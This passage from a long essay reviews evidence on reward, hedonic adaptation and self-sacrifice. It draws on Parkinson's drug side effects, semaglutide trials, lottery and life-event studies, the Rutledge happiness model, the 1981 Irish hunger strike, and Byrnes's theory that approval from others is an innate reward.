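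These six patients may always have had permissive views and lacked only the desire to act on them, or their views may have shifted to fit their new behavior. Nobody interviewed them before treatment, so there is no way to tell which. The proportion who approved is probably too high, because only nine of the 33 patients who had reported hypersexuality took part. One of those who declined said it would be too embarrassing.

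Patients may also endorse an urge because they don't know where it came from. *Parkinson's UK's Impulse control behaviours* explains that a behavior may begin small, feel enjoyable or harmless, and grow stronger over time. Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, surveyed 43 Swedish patients whose behavior had changed during treatment. Only 56% had noticed the connection to their medicine themselves. But knowing the cause does not always lead patients to reject the effects. All of Tayim's patients attributed their changed behavior to their medicine by the time of the interview, and some still approved of the changes.

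Most of the Swedish patients rated the effect on their families and close relationships as mild to moderate, and the effect on work and money as slight. Those ratings come from the minority who returned the questionnaire, and relatives may see things differently. A husband who has gambled away savings can sincerely report that he loves his wife as much as ever, while she can reasonably judge his love by what he did with the money. McKeown and colleagues interviewed 13 carers and describe a considerable burden on families.

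This gives some support to the claim that long-held values survive a change in the reward signal. But agonists are a weak test. They make gambling or sex more compelling without making a wife's company less rewarding, so an attachment to her would survive even if it depended entirely on continuing reward. The periods are also short. Corvol's patients were in the study for 3.3 years on average, and many had been married for decades. A harder test would be to remove the reward from something a person has wanted for years and see whether they still want it.

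### Turning appetite down

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, come closer to that test. They imitate a gut hormone that the body releases after eating, and they reduce appetite by acting on both the brain and the gut. Many people who take them for obesity report less "food noise", or constant, intrusive thoughts about food.

*Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide* (Choi, Nho and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who took a related drug and had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. For the first few months, the patient's preoccupation with food almost disappeared, along with a pattern of slow electrical activity that had accompanied such preoccupation in other patients. Both returned after about five months, although the patient was still taking the drug. This is only one person, but it suggests that the drug may reduce preoccupation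 with food by suppressing a signal rather than by lastingly changing what the person has learned to want.

For the office worker with the doughnuts, such a drug would weaken the urge to eat them without changing the resolution to eat fewer sweets. Most people who seek treatment for obesity want this effect, so their approval is unsurprising. Their situation differs from that of Parkinson's patients who developed new urges as a side effect.

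Alcohol provides a better test because some trial participants have no plan to give it up. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot et al., 2025) reports a nine-week trial that gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults who were not seeking treatment for their drinking. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less when offered it in a laboratory. In daily life, they had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days.

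The drug may have made the third or fourth drink less appealing without reducing the value of the occasions for drinking, such as a regular evening with friends. The trial measured drinks and cravings, which can't confirm this. Nine weeks is also little time for a habit of many years to fade. Someone who meets friends at a bar once a week would have had only nine evenings to learn that beer no longer tasted as good.

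## Hedonic adaptation and the pursuit of things that stop pleasing

Pleasure in something often fades even when no drug suppresses it. A family that moves to a bigger house may be delighted for a month and barely notice the extra room a year later. This is an example of hedonic adaptation, in which the change in happiness after a good or bad event fades over time. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that it keeps people on a "hedonic treadmill", working for improvements that never make them happier for long. If that is right, people who keep working for such improvements either want something other than pleasure or are bad at getting pleasure.

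### Lottery winners and accident victims

The most famous evidence for the hedonic treadmill is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978). The researchers interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois state lottery, 22 controls from the same areas, and 29 people recently paralyzed in accidents. Everyone rated their present happiness from 0 to 5, and also how much they enjoyed everyday activities such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

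| Group | Present happiness | Enjoyment of everyday activities |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 2.96 | 3.48 |

"Lottery Winners and Accident Victims: Is Happiness Relative?" (1978) reported that people paralyzed in accidents were clearly less happy than the controls, although people often cite it as showing that winners and victims end up equally happy. Readers were surprised that the victims still rated their happiness above the middle of the scale. The lottery winners were not detectably happier than the controls, and they enjoyed everyday activities such as eating breakfast less, perhaps because these seemed dull compared with winning a fortune.

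With only 22 winners and 22 controls, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference between them, so it could easily have missed a moderate lasting benefit. The researchers also met everyone only once, after the event. Clark, Diener and colleagues point out in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that people who end up paralyzed may have been unusually happy beforehand, for instance because outgoing people take up more of the activities that cause such injuries. In that case, comparing them with other people would understate how much happiness they had lost.

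A textbook chapter from Replication Index (2026) objects that the treadmill theory cannot explain lasting happiness, such as that of couples who have been happy together for 50 years. To find out whether such couples are exceptions, researchers need to follow the same people from before a life event until years after it.

### What fades and what lasts

Clark and his team analyzed 20 years of a German survey that asked people annually how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10. They had more than 130,000 answers and compared each person's answers only with that person's other answers. Satisfaction rose most around a wedding and then returned to about its earlier level, even though the analysis followed only people who stayed married. The death of a husband or wife caused the largest fall of any event, but most of it had disappeared after two years. People also recovered from divorce.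 A new baby made mothers more satisfied for a while, but by the time the child was two or three, both parents were less satisfied than before.

Unemployment was different. The table gives its effect on people who remained unemployed, relative to being outside the labor force altogether.

| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 |
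| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 |

Having a job added 0.23 points to men's satisfaction, so a man who became unemployed lost about one point in the first year. He regained little of it while he stayed out of work. The last two figures for women come from very few people and could be chance. The analysis held household income constant, so the loss of wages does not explain the effect. Men's satisfaction was already lower than usual up to four years before they became unemployed.

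The German survey also provides evidence on disability, which Clark's paper does not cover. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* summarizes work by the psychologist Richard Lucas, who found that satisfaction drops sharply when people become disabled and recovers slowly, perhaps never completely if the disability is severe. Lucas also found that people took about seven years to recover from the death of a spouse, much longer than in Clark's analysis, which Lucas co-authored. Estimates of how fast people adapt evidently depend on the statistical method. Findings on marriage also differ. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review that found people adapt completely to marriage, while *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, from 2026, cites evidence that its effects can last.

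An Australian study examined 18 kinds of event in a sample of 14,000 people between 2002 and 2016 (UTS, 2020). Indiana Public Media (2021) reports that the benefits of good events generally wore off after two years, and that people recovered from bad ones after about four. The benefits of a large financial gain were among those that faded.

Lotteries give a better test of how money affects well-being, because chance decides who wins. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players years after their wins, with separate questions about happiness, life satisfaction and mental health. Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that large wins made people more satisfied with their lives but not necessarily happier. The Australian gains may have faded because they often came with other changes, such as a death before an inheritance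 or longer hours after a raise. On this evidence, Brickman's conclusion about lottery winners was wrong for satisfaction but may have been roughly right for happiness.

Some apparent adaptation may also come from how people use the rating scale. A woman who rates her life 7 before a promotion and 7 two years later may feel no better, or she may feel better and now expect more from a life she would call a 7. In 2025, *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* looked for such rescaling in about 650,000 German answers from 1991 to 2022. If people's scales have stretched, the same event should move their answers less than it once did, and the average effect of five major events did shrink by about 35%. But the events themselves may have changed. Divorce, for example, carries less stigma than it used to. The result also concerns a whole population over three decades, so it does not show how much any one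 person rescales after a promotion.

### Satisfaction and mood

Life satisfaction is a judgment about how life is going, while mood is how a person feels at the time. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people to compare how events affect the two. Buecker (2023) cites it for the finding that major events affect satisfaction for longer than they affect mood.

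Life satisfaction and happiness sometimes move in opposite directions. Inquirer's *Major life events have the biggest effect on well-being, says study* reports that in the Australian study, satisfaction was high in the first year after childbirth while happiness declined. The study also found that marriage raised satisfaction without improving mood. A mother who has slept badly for months can feel miserable on most days and still sincerely say that her life is going well.

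Mood, rather than satisfaction, is what researchers have tried to explain with prediction errors.

### Why an expected prize pleases less

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose repeatedly between a certain sum of money and a gamble. Every two or three rounds, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The team found that an equation based on recent rounds fitted the ratings well:

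H(t) = w₀ + Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ (w₁·CRⱼ + w₂·EVⱼ + w₃·RPEⱼ)

The sum runs over every round j up to the present round t. CR is the guaranteed amount, if the person took it. If the person gambled instead, EV is the gamble's expected value, or average payout, and RPE is the actual payout minus that average. The weights, w, measure how strongly each quantity affects happiness. The forgetting factor γ, which averaged 0.61, makes older rounds count for less. A payment from five rounds ago therefore had 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of one just received.

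All three weights were positive, but prediction error had a larger weight than expected value. As a result, the same prize pleases a person less when they expected it. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose happiness rises by 4 points per pound of expected value and 7 points per pound of prediction error. The table shows how winning £2 affects happiness at different odds.

| Chance of winning £2 | Effect of the expectation | Effect of the surprise | Total |
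|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 | 7 × 1.80 = 12.6 | 13.4 |
| 50% | 4 × 1.00 = 4.0 | 7 × 1.00 = 7.0 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 4 × 1.80 = 7.2 | 7 × 0.20 = 1.4 | 8.6 |

When the chance of winning is 90%, the person already enjoys most of the benefit while waiting, and the win itself adds little. In the model, getting nothing can also please someone if the alternative was losing £2.

Participants earned an average of £28.51 over 150 rounds but were no happier at the end than at the start. The equation explained about 47% of the variation in their ratings, and the pattern held among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* lists a later replication by another team, which mostly confirmed the results. The evidence for a link to dopamine is weaker. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with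 later happiness, but the original team found no significant evidence that rewards affected happiness through this activity. They also cite a study in which L-dopa did not improve healthy volunteers' mood.

Rutledge and his colleagues suggest that a similar process could produce the hedonic treadmill, as people keep updating their expectations to match their circumstances. This is plausible, but the equation alone does not imply it. Because the equation gives certain rewards a positive weight, someone who received a guaranteed £1 in every round would be permanently happier by about 2.6 times the effect of a single £1. For the benefit to fade completely, the person's standards would also have to rise, and an experiment with small prizes provides little evidence about how standards rise over years of marriage or a career.

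### Less happiness without less reward

A later experiment separated the surprise of winning from the size of the payout. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked 75 people to bet on races between two cars. Participants could see how many points each car would pay, but they had to learn from experience which car was likelier to win. The payouts varied at random, so their size did not help predict later races. People were much happier after winning than after losing, with average ratings of 64 and 35 when the odds were stable. The surprise of a win explained their happiness better than the amount by which the points exceeded their expectations. Yet people considered payout size when choosing a car, so they evidently pursued something that their happiness tracked poorly.

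This makes fading happiness an unreliable sign of fading reward. The trained mouse's cheese was just as rewarding once the mouse fully expected it. If people's momentary happiness mostly follows prediction errors, a husband who no longer feels thrilled by his wife's company may be getting as much reward from it as ever, and he would have reason to keep seeking her company because he has learned to expect that reward. Pursuing what no longer thrills would then be normal behavior for a learner that values its rewards correctly.

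The other possibility is that the reward itself shrinks as people get used to something, and explanations of how adaptation evolved often assume this.

### Why happiness might have evolved to be relative

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker proposed one such explanation in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treated happiness as an evolved measuring instrument that guides choices. In their model, happiness has a limited range, and people cannot detect very small differences in how happy they feel. This creates the same design problem as a kitchen scale with only ten marks, which would be useless for comparing two bags of flour if the marks ran from a gram to a ton.

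The best design for a kitchen scale puts the marks close together around the weights the cook is likely to measure. Similarly, happiness should respond most strongly to differences around what a person can currently expect. A forager who usually finds between 10 and 12 pieces of fruit a day needs to feel the difference between 10 and 12. If she moves to a valley where 50 is normal, she needs to feel the difference between 50 and 52, so the sensitive range has to shift upward, and 50 soon feels ordinary. Rayo and Becker give the same explanation for why people compare themselves with their neighbors, whose success is evidence of what is achievable.

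Under the theory's assumptions about the instrument, relative happiness could have been evolutionarily useful. The theory does not show that those assumptions hold in the brain, or that selection for better choices produced hedonic adaptation in humans.

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used simulated learners that searched a grid for food to test a different possible benefit, faster learning. The researchers scored each learner by its objective reward, mainly the food it obtained, but trained it on a subjective reward that could also include how much the food differed from what the learner expected or from a fixed aspiration level. They treated this subjective reward as a rough measure of the learner's happiness.

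A row of four squares, with food worth 1 in the last, shows how an aspiration can help. An ordinary learner gets 0 in every empty square and has no reason to prefer a new square to one it has already visited, so it wanders. A learner with an aspiration of 0.95 subtracts that amount from every reward, so it gets −0.95 in an empty square. It learns to rate the squares it has tried below those it hasn't, so it moves on and soon reaches the food. There it gets only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, but it stays because every other square is worse.

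On a 7 × 7 grid where the food stayed in one place, the best learners that used only an aspiration scored an average of 2,097, compared with 1,322 for ordinary learners. Adding expectations did not help. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, ordinary learners scored 840, those with only an aspiration scored 2,669, and those that also had expectations scored 2,846. The ordinary learners had given the old location such a high value that they kept returning to it long after the food had gone.

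These results support the usefulness of comparison more than that of adapting to what one has, which helped mainly when the world changed. The ordinary learners were also easy to beat because they explored largely at random. Dubey and colleagues mention that a bonus for novelty could also encourage exploration, and humans are innately curious. The researchers also searched for the best aspiration level and gave it to the learner. Learners whose aspirations were too high did worse and were very unhappy.

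The learner at the food is still a useful counterexample to the common inference from the hedonic treadmill that things aren't worth keeping once they stop pleasing us. It gets almost no subjective reward from the food, yet it is in the best place on the grid by both its own standards and its designer's. A person who feels only slightly pleased with a good job might likewise be right to keep it.

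### Why people keep going

Suppose a lawyer has had four promotions, each of which pleased her for about three months, and now works every weekend for a fifth. She may believe that this one will make her happy for years. Or seeing a rival's new title may trigger a strong urge to get the promotion, whether or not she expects to enjoy it. She may also want it for the interesting cases, her colleagues' respect or her family's security. Giving her an accurate forecast of how she will feel would help distinguish these explanations. If she had only mispredicted her happiness, she should lose interest. Otherwise she would keep pursuing the promotion, and what she thought of it on reflection would help show whether she was following an urge or something she valued.

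Psychologists have found many errors of the kind the lawyer might be making in studies of affective forecasting, which is how people predict their own feelings. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. They expected a refusal to hurt for years. But among former colleagues who had already been through the decision, those recently refused tenure were about as happy as those who got it. In *Location, Location, Location* (2003), Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert followed students whose university assigned them to houses by lottery. The students expected the house to affect their happiness greatly, but a year later those in desirable and undesirable houses were almost equally happy.

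Some of these errors may come from how the questions were worded. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that people predicting their feelings think about how they will feel about the event, but people later asked how they feel in general think about their whole lives. When the questions matched, predictions of how intensely people would feel were considerably more accurate. The housing lottery is also a poor guide to the effects of unemployment, which causes lasting harm. Misprediction probably explains part of the treadmill, particularly for things people have never had. It explains the lawyer's behavior less convincingly, since the lawyer has had four chances to learn how long the pleasure lasts.

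Wanting without liking, which the evidence on addiction supports, could explain why the lawyer feels driven despite that experience. But that kind of wanting depends on cues, so it fits an impulsive purchase or the office worker's second doughnut better than a years-long plan that she still endorses when nothing has reminded her of her rival. No study has measured how much of people's long-term ambition comes from cue-triggered wanting.

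The best evidence that people pursue things for reasons other than their own happiness comes from studies that ask people separately what they would choose and what would make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones gave people pairs of imaginary options, such as a job paying $80,000 with time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with time for only six. About 83% of the time, people said they would choose the option they thought would make them happier. When the two answers differed, considerations such as a sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and the happiness of one's family helped to explain the choice.

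Misprediction cannot explain these disagreements, because the people who chose the less happy option predicted that it would make them less happy. They may have been wrong about what they would really choose, but the same team found similar differences in a real decision. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014) surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts. The trade-offs implied by those rankings differed substantially from those implied by the students' expected happiness. Expected life satisfaction matched the rankings better than expected day-to-day happiness did, but still imperfectly.

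Having children may be a similar choice on a larger scale. A couple who decide to have a second child already know how tiring the first year is, so they probably don't expect a year of good moods. They may still expect a more satisfying life, and the German results suggest that on average they will be disappointed within a few years. Or they may want the child whether or not it makes them happier.

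Using their model, Rutledge and colleagues calculate that an airline could leave an average passenger happier overall about a one-hour delay by first announcing a 50% chance of a six-hour one. People who wanted only to feel good from moment to moment should welcome such false alarms. Most passengers would presumably resent the airline for lying to them, although nobody seems to have tested this.

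People who choose against their own happiness may still be following their reward circuitry, however. Byrnes lists the respect of other people as an innate reward, so a student who picks a prestigious hospital over a pleasant one may be pursuing that reward even though the choice will not make her happier. A sense of purpose is harder to connect to any one innate reward. The 83% agreement suggests that expected happiness, or something closely related to it, still guides most decisions. Clara's decision to keep her promise and attend a dinner she expects to be dull is among the other 17%.

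## Ascetics, hunger strikers and meditators

Clara spends one dull evening keeping her promise. Other people give up food for weeks or sex for life, and some hunger strikers die. The innate reward circuits respond to few things more strongly than food and sex, so if anyone has stopped following those circuits, it should be these people.

### Fasting and celibacy

During Ramadan, healthy adult Muslims go without food, drink and sex from dawn to sunset for 29 or 30 days. The Pew Research Center surveyed Muslims in 39 countries and territories for *The World's Muslims* (2012), and in the median country 93% said they fasted. Some probably exaggerated, because a missed fast is embarrassing to admit. Even so, a very large number of people resist hunger and thirst for a month every year. The fast ends each evening, usually with a shared meal that tastes better after the wait, so it delays the innate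 rewards of eating more than it removes them.

Celibacy doesn't bring the same relief. A Roman Catholic priest who promises celibacy at 27 and dies at 77 has given up sex and marriage for 50 years. In *A Secret World* (1990), Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former priest, estimated that only about half of American priests were living celibately at any one time. Many of the priests he interviewed were in therapy, so he probably overestimated how many fail. But even a much lower failure rate would show that a sincere vow doesn't remove the sex drive, and that priests often break the vow because of it.

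### The hunger strike of 1981

In March 1976 the British government announced that it would end special category status, under which it had treated paramilitary prisoners in Northern Ireland differently from ordinary criminals. Republican prisoners refused to wear prison uniforms and wrapped themselves in blankets instead, and by 1978 more than 300 had joined the protest. Seven of them began a hunger strike in October 1980 and ended it after 53 days, when there were signs of a concession, but they did not get the status back. On 1 March 1981 Bobby Sands, the leader of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) prisoners in the Maze Prison, refused food, and other men joined him over the following months. Melaugh's *The Hunger Strike of 1981* lists all 23 who took part.

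| How each man's strike ended | Men | Days without food |
|---|---|---|
| He died | 10 | 46 to 73 |
| His family had him taken off the strike | 4 | 42 to 70 |
| He came off for medical reasons | 2 | about 12, and 32 |
| He stopped because his family was going to intervene | 1 | 55 |
| He stopped on 3 October, when the whole strike ended | 6 | 13 to 55 |

Together the men went about 1,127 days without food, or roughly 3,400 meals at three a day. Only one man, whose family was about to intervene, is listed as ending his own strike early. If the men had refused each meal with the 99% reliability of the former drug user in the earlier example, they would have given in about 34 times. Nineteen of the 23 joined after Sands had died, so they knew the strike could kill them.

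Hunger usually eases after the first few days without food, so the later refusals are less remarkable than one might think from the total. The strikers were also volunteers from a group of several hundred committed protesters, and most people would not have lasted nearly as long. But these men had strong innate reasons to eat and almost never did, though they could have at any time.

### People who seek out effort and pain

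Mountaineers put up with hardship without a religious or political cause. An Everest expedition usually means about two months of cold, nausea and breathlessness. *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey et al., 2020) found that about two-thirds of first-time climbers between 2006 and 2019 reached the summit, and about 1% died.

Such behavior conflicts with what psychologists call the law of least work. When two options bring similar rewards, people and other animals learn to choose the easier one. Yet *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) collects many cases in which effort seems to make things more valuable. Mountaineers say they value climbing because it is so hard. People will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture assembled by an expert. Rats value food more after working hard for it, and experimenters have found similar effects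 in pigeons, starlings and locusts.

Inzlicht and his co-authors distinguish two ways in which this could happen, starting from a standard formula for the expected value of making an effort:

EV(effort) = Σ Pr(outcomeᵢ) × Value(outcomeᵢ) + Value(effort)

The first part multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. The second part is any reward from the effort itself, minus the effort's drawbacks. Effort might make the outcome more valuable, so that a summit means more to someone who climbed it. Or the effort might be rewarding in itself, whether or not the climber reaches the top.

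Suppose a climber values being on the summit at 10 and the effort of the climb at −8 (the numbers are invented). The table shows the value of setting out when her chance of success is 50%, and after a bad weather forecast reduces it to 35%.

| What effort does for her | 50% chance of the summit | 35% chance of the summit |
|---|---|---|
| It is only a cost | −3 | −4.5 |
| It doubles the value of the summit | 2 | −1 |
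| It is also worth 5 in itself | 2 | 0.5 |

If effort only counted against going, she would never go. In good weather, either kind of added value is enough to make her leave her tent. After the bad forecast, she goes only if she finds the exertion itself rewarding.

Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence that effort raises the value of its results than that people value effort itself, and they describe the mountaineers' testimony as anecdotal. But effort can become rewarding through learning. Rats that had earned rewards by pressing a lever hard later persisted longer at running down a runway than rats that had only needed to press it gently. Children and college students showed the same pattern after earning rewards for hard mental tasks. *The pleasure of effort* describes newer experiments in which rewards depended on cardiovascular signs of exertion rather than performance. Participants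 were then more willing to take on effort. For people who have learned this way, the feeling of exertion is a cue for reward, like the tone that came before the mouse's cheese.

Many animals will also work for food when the same food is available free. *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* lists rats, pigeons, pigs and maned wolves among them, along with captive grizzly bears that spent more time opening food boxes than eating the free food. One explanation is that the animals gather information about where they might find food in future. If so, animals that never have to search for unpredictable food would have less reason to work for food they could get free, and *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* reports that pet dogs showed no preference for working.

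Not everyone accepts that people value effort. The psychologist Erik Bijleveld told Baisas, in *Study confirms that thinking hard is unpleasant*, that people may choose demanding activities such as chess despite the effort. Neuroscience News describes a 2026 review which argues that people avoid *wasted* effort and will work when the benefits justify it. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) found that people tended to value a reward less when they still had to put in effort for it and more once they had done so, though individuals differed.

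*Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025) suggests that there may be no paradox, because people might seek effort only when it brings them more reward. It also considers that people may credit the effort with good feelings that come from the outcome, or that valuing effort may be an adaptation that keeps people from doing too little. On any of these explanations, reward still influences people who seek out hardship. Mountaineers and marathon runners are therefore weak evidence that people can act against their reward circuitry. Most of the experiments also involved far less suffering than mountaineering does.

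### What could pay for the sacrifice

Perhaps a hunger striker has decided that his cause matters more than his life, and acts on that decision whatever his reward circuitry produces. Or the sacrifice may bring him other rewards, such as pride, esteem, belonging or relief from guilt, that outweigh the food he gives up.

Experiments show that suffering can relieve guilt. For *Cleansing the Soul by Hurting the Flesh* (2011), Bastian, Jetten and Fasoli asked some people to write about a time they had behaved badly and others to write about an everyday interaction. The everyday group then held a hand in ice water. Some of the people who had written about bad behavior did the same, and the others did a similar but painless task. Those who had written about bad behavior kept their hands in the ice water longer than the everyday group and rated it as more painful. The ice water also reduced their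 guilt more than the painless task did. A penitent who fasts may get similar relief, although a few minutes of cold water are a poor model of years of self-denial.

Sacrifice can also help hold a community together. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, examined 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, such as limits on food, property or sexual relationships, lasted longer. The same was not true of secular communes. Sosis and Bressler were testing the theory that costly practices deter people who want the benefits of a group without contributing. Members who stay gain neighbors they can rely on. The study measured how long groups survived, so it doesn't show why any one member gave up meat or marriage. Communes that lasted longer may also have had more time to add rules.

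Esteem is a likely motive too, since people notice how hard others are trying and adjust their own effort. In 12 studies with 1,957 participants, Emily Zohar and Michael Inzlicht found that people worked harder when the norm was to work hard, but did not work less when the norm was to take it easy (described in a research roundup by Lewis, 2026, in *Inside the Mind*).

People also give more to charity when giving is painful or takes effort. The 2018 review by Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola describes experiments on this "martyrdom effect" in which people donated more when the fundraiser was a five-mile run than when it was a picnic, and contributed more to a common fund when they had to keep their hands in ice water. But people were less likely to take part in a painful fundraiser when there was an obvious, painless way to raise money for the same cause. The more recent *Effort produces after-effects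 costly for others but valued for self* reports that past effort made a reward more valuable to people when they were working for themselves, but less valuable when the money went to someone else. The researchers suspect that the result might change if the other person were a friend or relative, so it may not apply to the hunger strikers, who were starving alongside close comrades.

The strikers could earn esteem by striking. According to Melaugh's chronology, voters elected Sands to the British Parliament on the fortieth day of his strike, with 30,492 votes, and an estimated 100,000 people attended his funeral. Anyone who joined later could expect his community to regard him as a hero if he died.

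Other events fit this explanation less well. The IRA leadership outside the prison had not wanted a second strike, and the main push came from the prisoners. In early July the strikers said they had no objection if the changes they wanted applied to every prisoner, even though this would have removed the visible mark of their special status. On 29 July, after six deaths, representatives of Sinn Féin and another republican party visited them and suggested suspending the strike for three months. The strikers refused, though they could have started eating with their own side's approval. Perhaps they cared more about the approval of the other prisoners or of the men who had already died, or they may simply have wanted to win.

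Death also counts against the idea that a hunger striker gains more reward than he gives up. A 25-year-old who stops on day 40 can expect perhaps 50 more years of meals, friends and family. If he continues, he gets at most a few more weeks of admiration while his body fails. Dying would be the more rewarding choice only if shame at stopping ruined most of those 50 years. Life after the strike could be good, at least for a man who had not chosen to stop. Laurence McKeown's family had him taken off the strike after 70 days, and he later earned a doctorate and wrote plays.

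However, a person can act on values he learned through reward without calculating his lifetime reward. Years of friendship and shared danger could have made loyalty to his comrades so valuable to a prisoner that he may act on it even when it kills him. On this account, reward helped to create the motive, but he does not receive enough reward from acting on it to make up for what he loses. The men who died were almost certainly misaligned if being aligned means living in a way that produces a lot of reward. If it means wanting the things that normally produce reward, they may have been pursuing one of them, the regard of other people, at the expense of all the rest.

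### Approval as an innate reward

Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025) proposes a mechanism, called Approval Reward, that makes other people's regard rewarding. A person gets a positive reward when someone they like or admire seems to feel good about them, and a negative one when that person seems to disapprove. The size of the reward depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and on how important they seem. This is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Byrnes thinks the same circuit, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces sympathy.

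The proposal matters for ascetics because it includes rewards for imagined approval as well as real approval. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans gets a small reward when he puts a pair on at home, because he briefly imagines his friends seeing him. Byrnes thinks that some people may do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and that they feel it as pride. When someone he admires praises one of his own blog posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it, and he came to suspect that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

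Under Byrnes's proposal, a hermit can keep praying without an audience because picturing God's approval or his abbot's produces a reward of its own. If he valued prayer only because it had once earned the abbot's praise, that value should fade over years alone in a cave, just as the mouse's tone lost its value when the cheese stopped coming. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes points out that people care how they would look in the eyes of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character.

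The proposal also applies to what people endorse on reflection. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and look down on readers, they will come to see walking as a real goal and reading as a bad habit, and will use willpower to read less. Among bookish friends, the same person would do the opposite. Byrnes argues that thinking about oneself usually involves thinking about how one looks to others, so desires others admire feel better to have. Similarly, a monk whose order reveres fasting would regard the fast as his own will and his hunger as an intrusion. If Byrnes is right, asking what a person endorses on reflection does not bypass the reward circuitry, because other people's approval has already influenced the answer.

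### Could any sacrifice count against it?

The proposal easily fits a hunger striker who wants his comrades' respect, one who defies his party's leaders but admires someone else more, and a hermit who has not seen anyone for years. Byrnes writes that people who see themselves as rebels are almost certainly following norms too, perhaps taken from film characters, historical figures or the ideal of being authentic. Since the imagined audience can be living, dead or fictional, it is hard to think of a sacrifice that no audience would approve of.

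Byrnes's exchange with a reader shows the same flexibility. The reader objected that approval alone could not explain how people first began to punish those who break norms. Until punishment is common, punishing someone doesn't show onlookers which norms the punisher values, so it earns no approval. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, through a mechanism he had not worked out in detail, and onlookers then learn to read anger as a sign of what the angry person values. The reader found this plausible, and it may well be true. But Byrnes saved the proposal by adding a second drive, and someone could do the same for almost any behavior that approval fails to explain.

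Evidence about the brain could refute the proposal more clearly than stories about behavior. Byrnes believes that two small, mutually inhibiting groups of neurons represent friend and enemy, much as separate groups represent hunger and fullness. He says that nobody has found them yet, as far as he knows. If researchers mapped the social circuits of the hypothalamus and found nothing that responded to another individual's attitude, that would be strong evidence against the proposal.

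Differences between people offer another test of the approval explanation. Byrnes suspects that the kind of sociopath who has unusually low physiological arousal gets very little Approval Reward but feels hunger normally. If the explanation is right, such people should rarely keep a private fast on principle. If they did so as often as other people, the explanation would look wrong, or at least unnecessary.

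A third test would compare Byrnes's view with a rival theory. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes the view that humans have a dedicated norm system, which learns the rules of their community and motivates them to follow those rules and punish violators. If so, people should absorb the prevailing rules even from a community they don't admire. On Byrnes's view, their norms should follow their admiration, so a novice who loses respect for his order and comes to admire its critics should soon find fasting pointless. A lapsed believer who despises his old church but still feels guilty when he eats meat on a Friday would be evidence for the norm system, unless his guilt comes from imagining the disapproval of someone he still admires, such as his grandmother.

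Byrnes is unsure how long imagined approval can last without real approval. In the *Notes*, he imagines a pessimist who argues that people's behavior deteriorates without social contact, so pride must need an occasional real experience of praise or of getting caught. An optimist replies that if it does, the need might depend on some adjustable feature of the brain. Long-term hermits would be informative, but there are few of them, and those who give up are probably underrepresented in the records.

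So far, the proposal offers a plausible mechanism for pride but explains particular sacrifices only after the fact. Even if it were confirmed, it would not show that ascetics want reward. Someone who wanted only the feeling of approval could stay in bed and daydream about being a saint. A monk who gets up at 3 a.m. to pray evidently wants to be devout, or to have God actually approve of him, and a daydream gives him neither. The wider debate on psychological hedonism addresses whether a motive like his should still count as seeking pleasure.

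### Pleasure without an outside source

The *Mahasaccaka Sutta*, an early Buddhist discourse, describes the Buddha fasting until he was emaciated, then giving it up as useless. He then remembered entering the first jhana, a state of joyful absorption, while sitting in the shade of a tree in his youth, and asked himself why he should fear a pleasure that had nothing to do with sensual desire.

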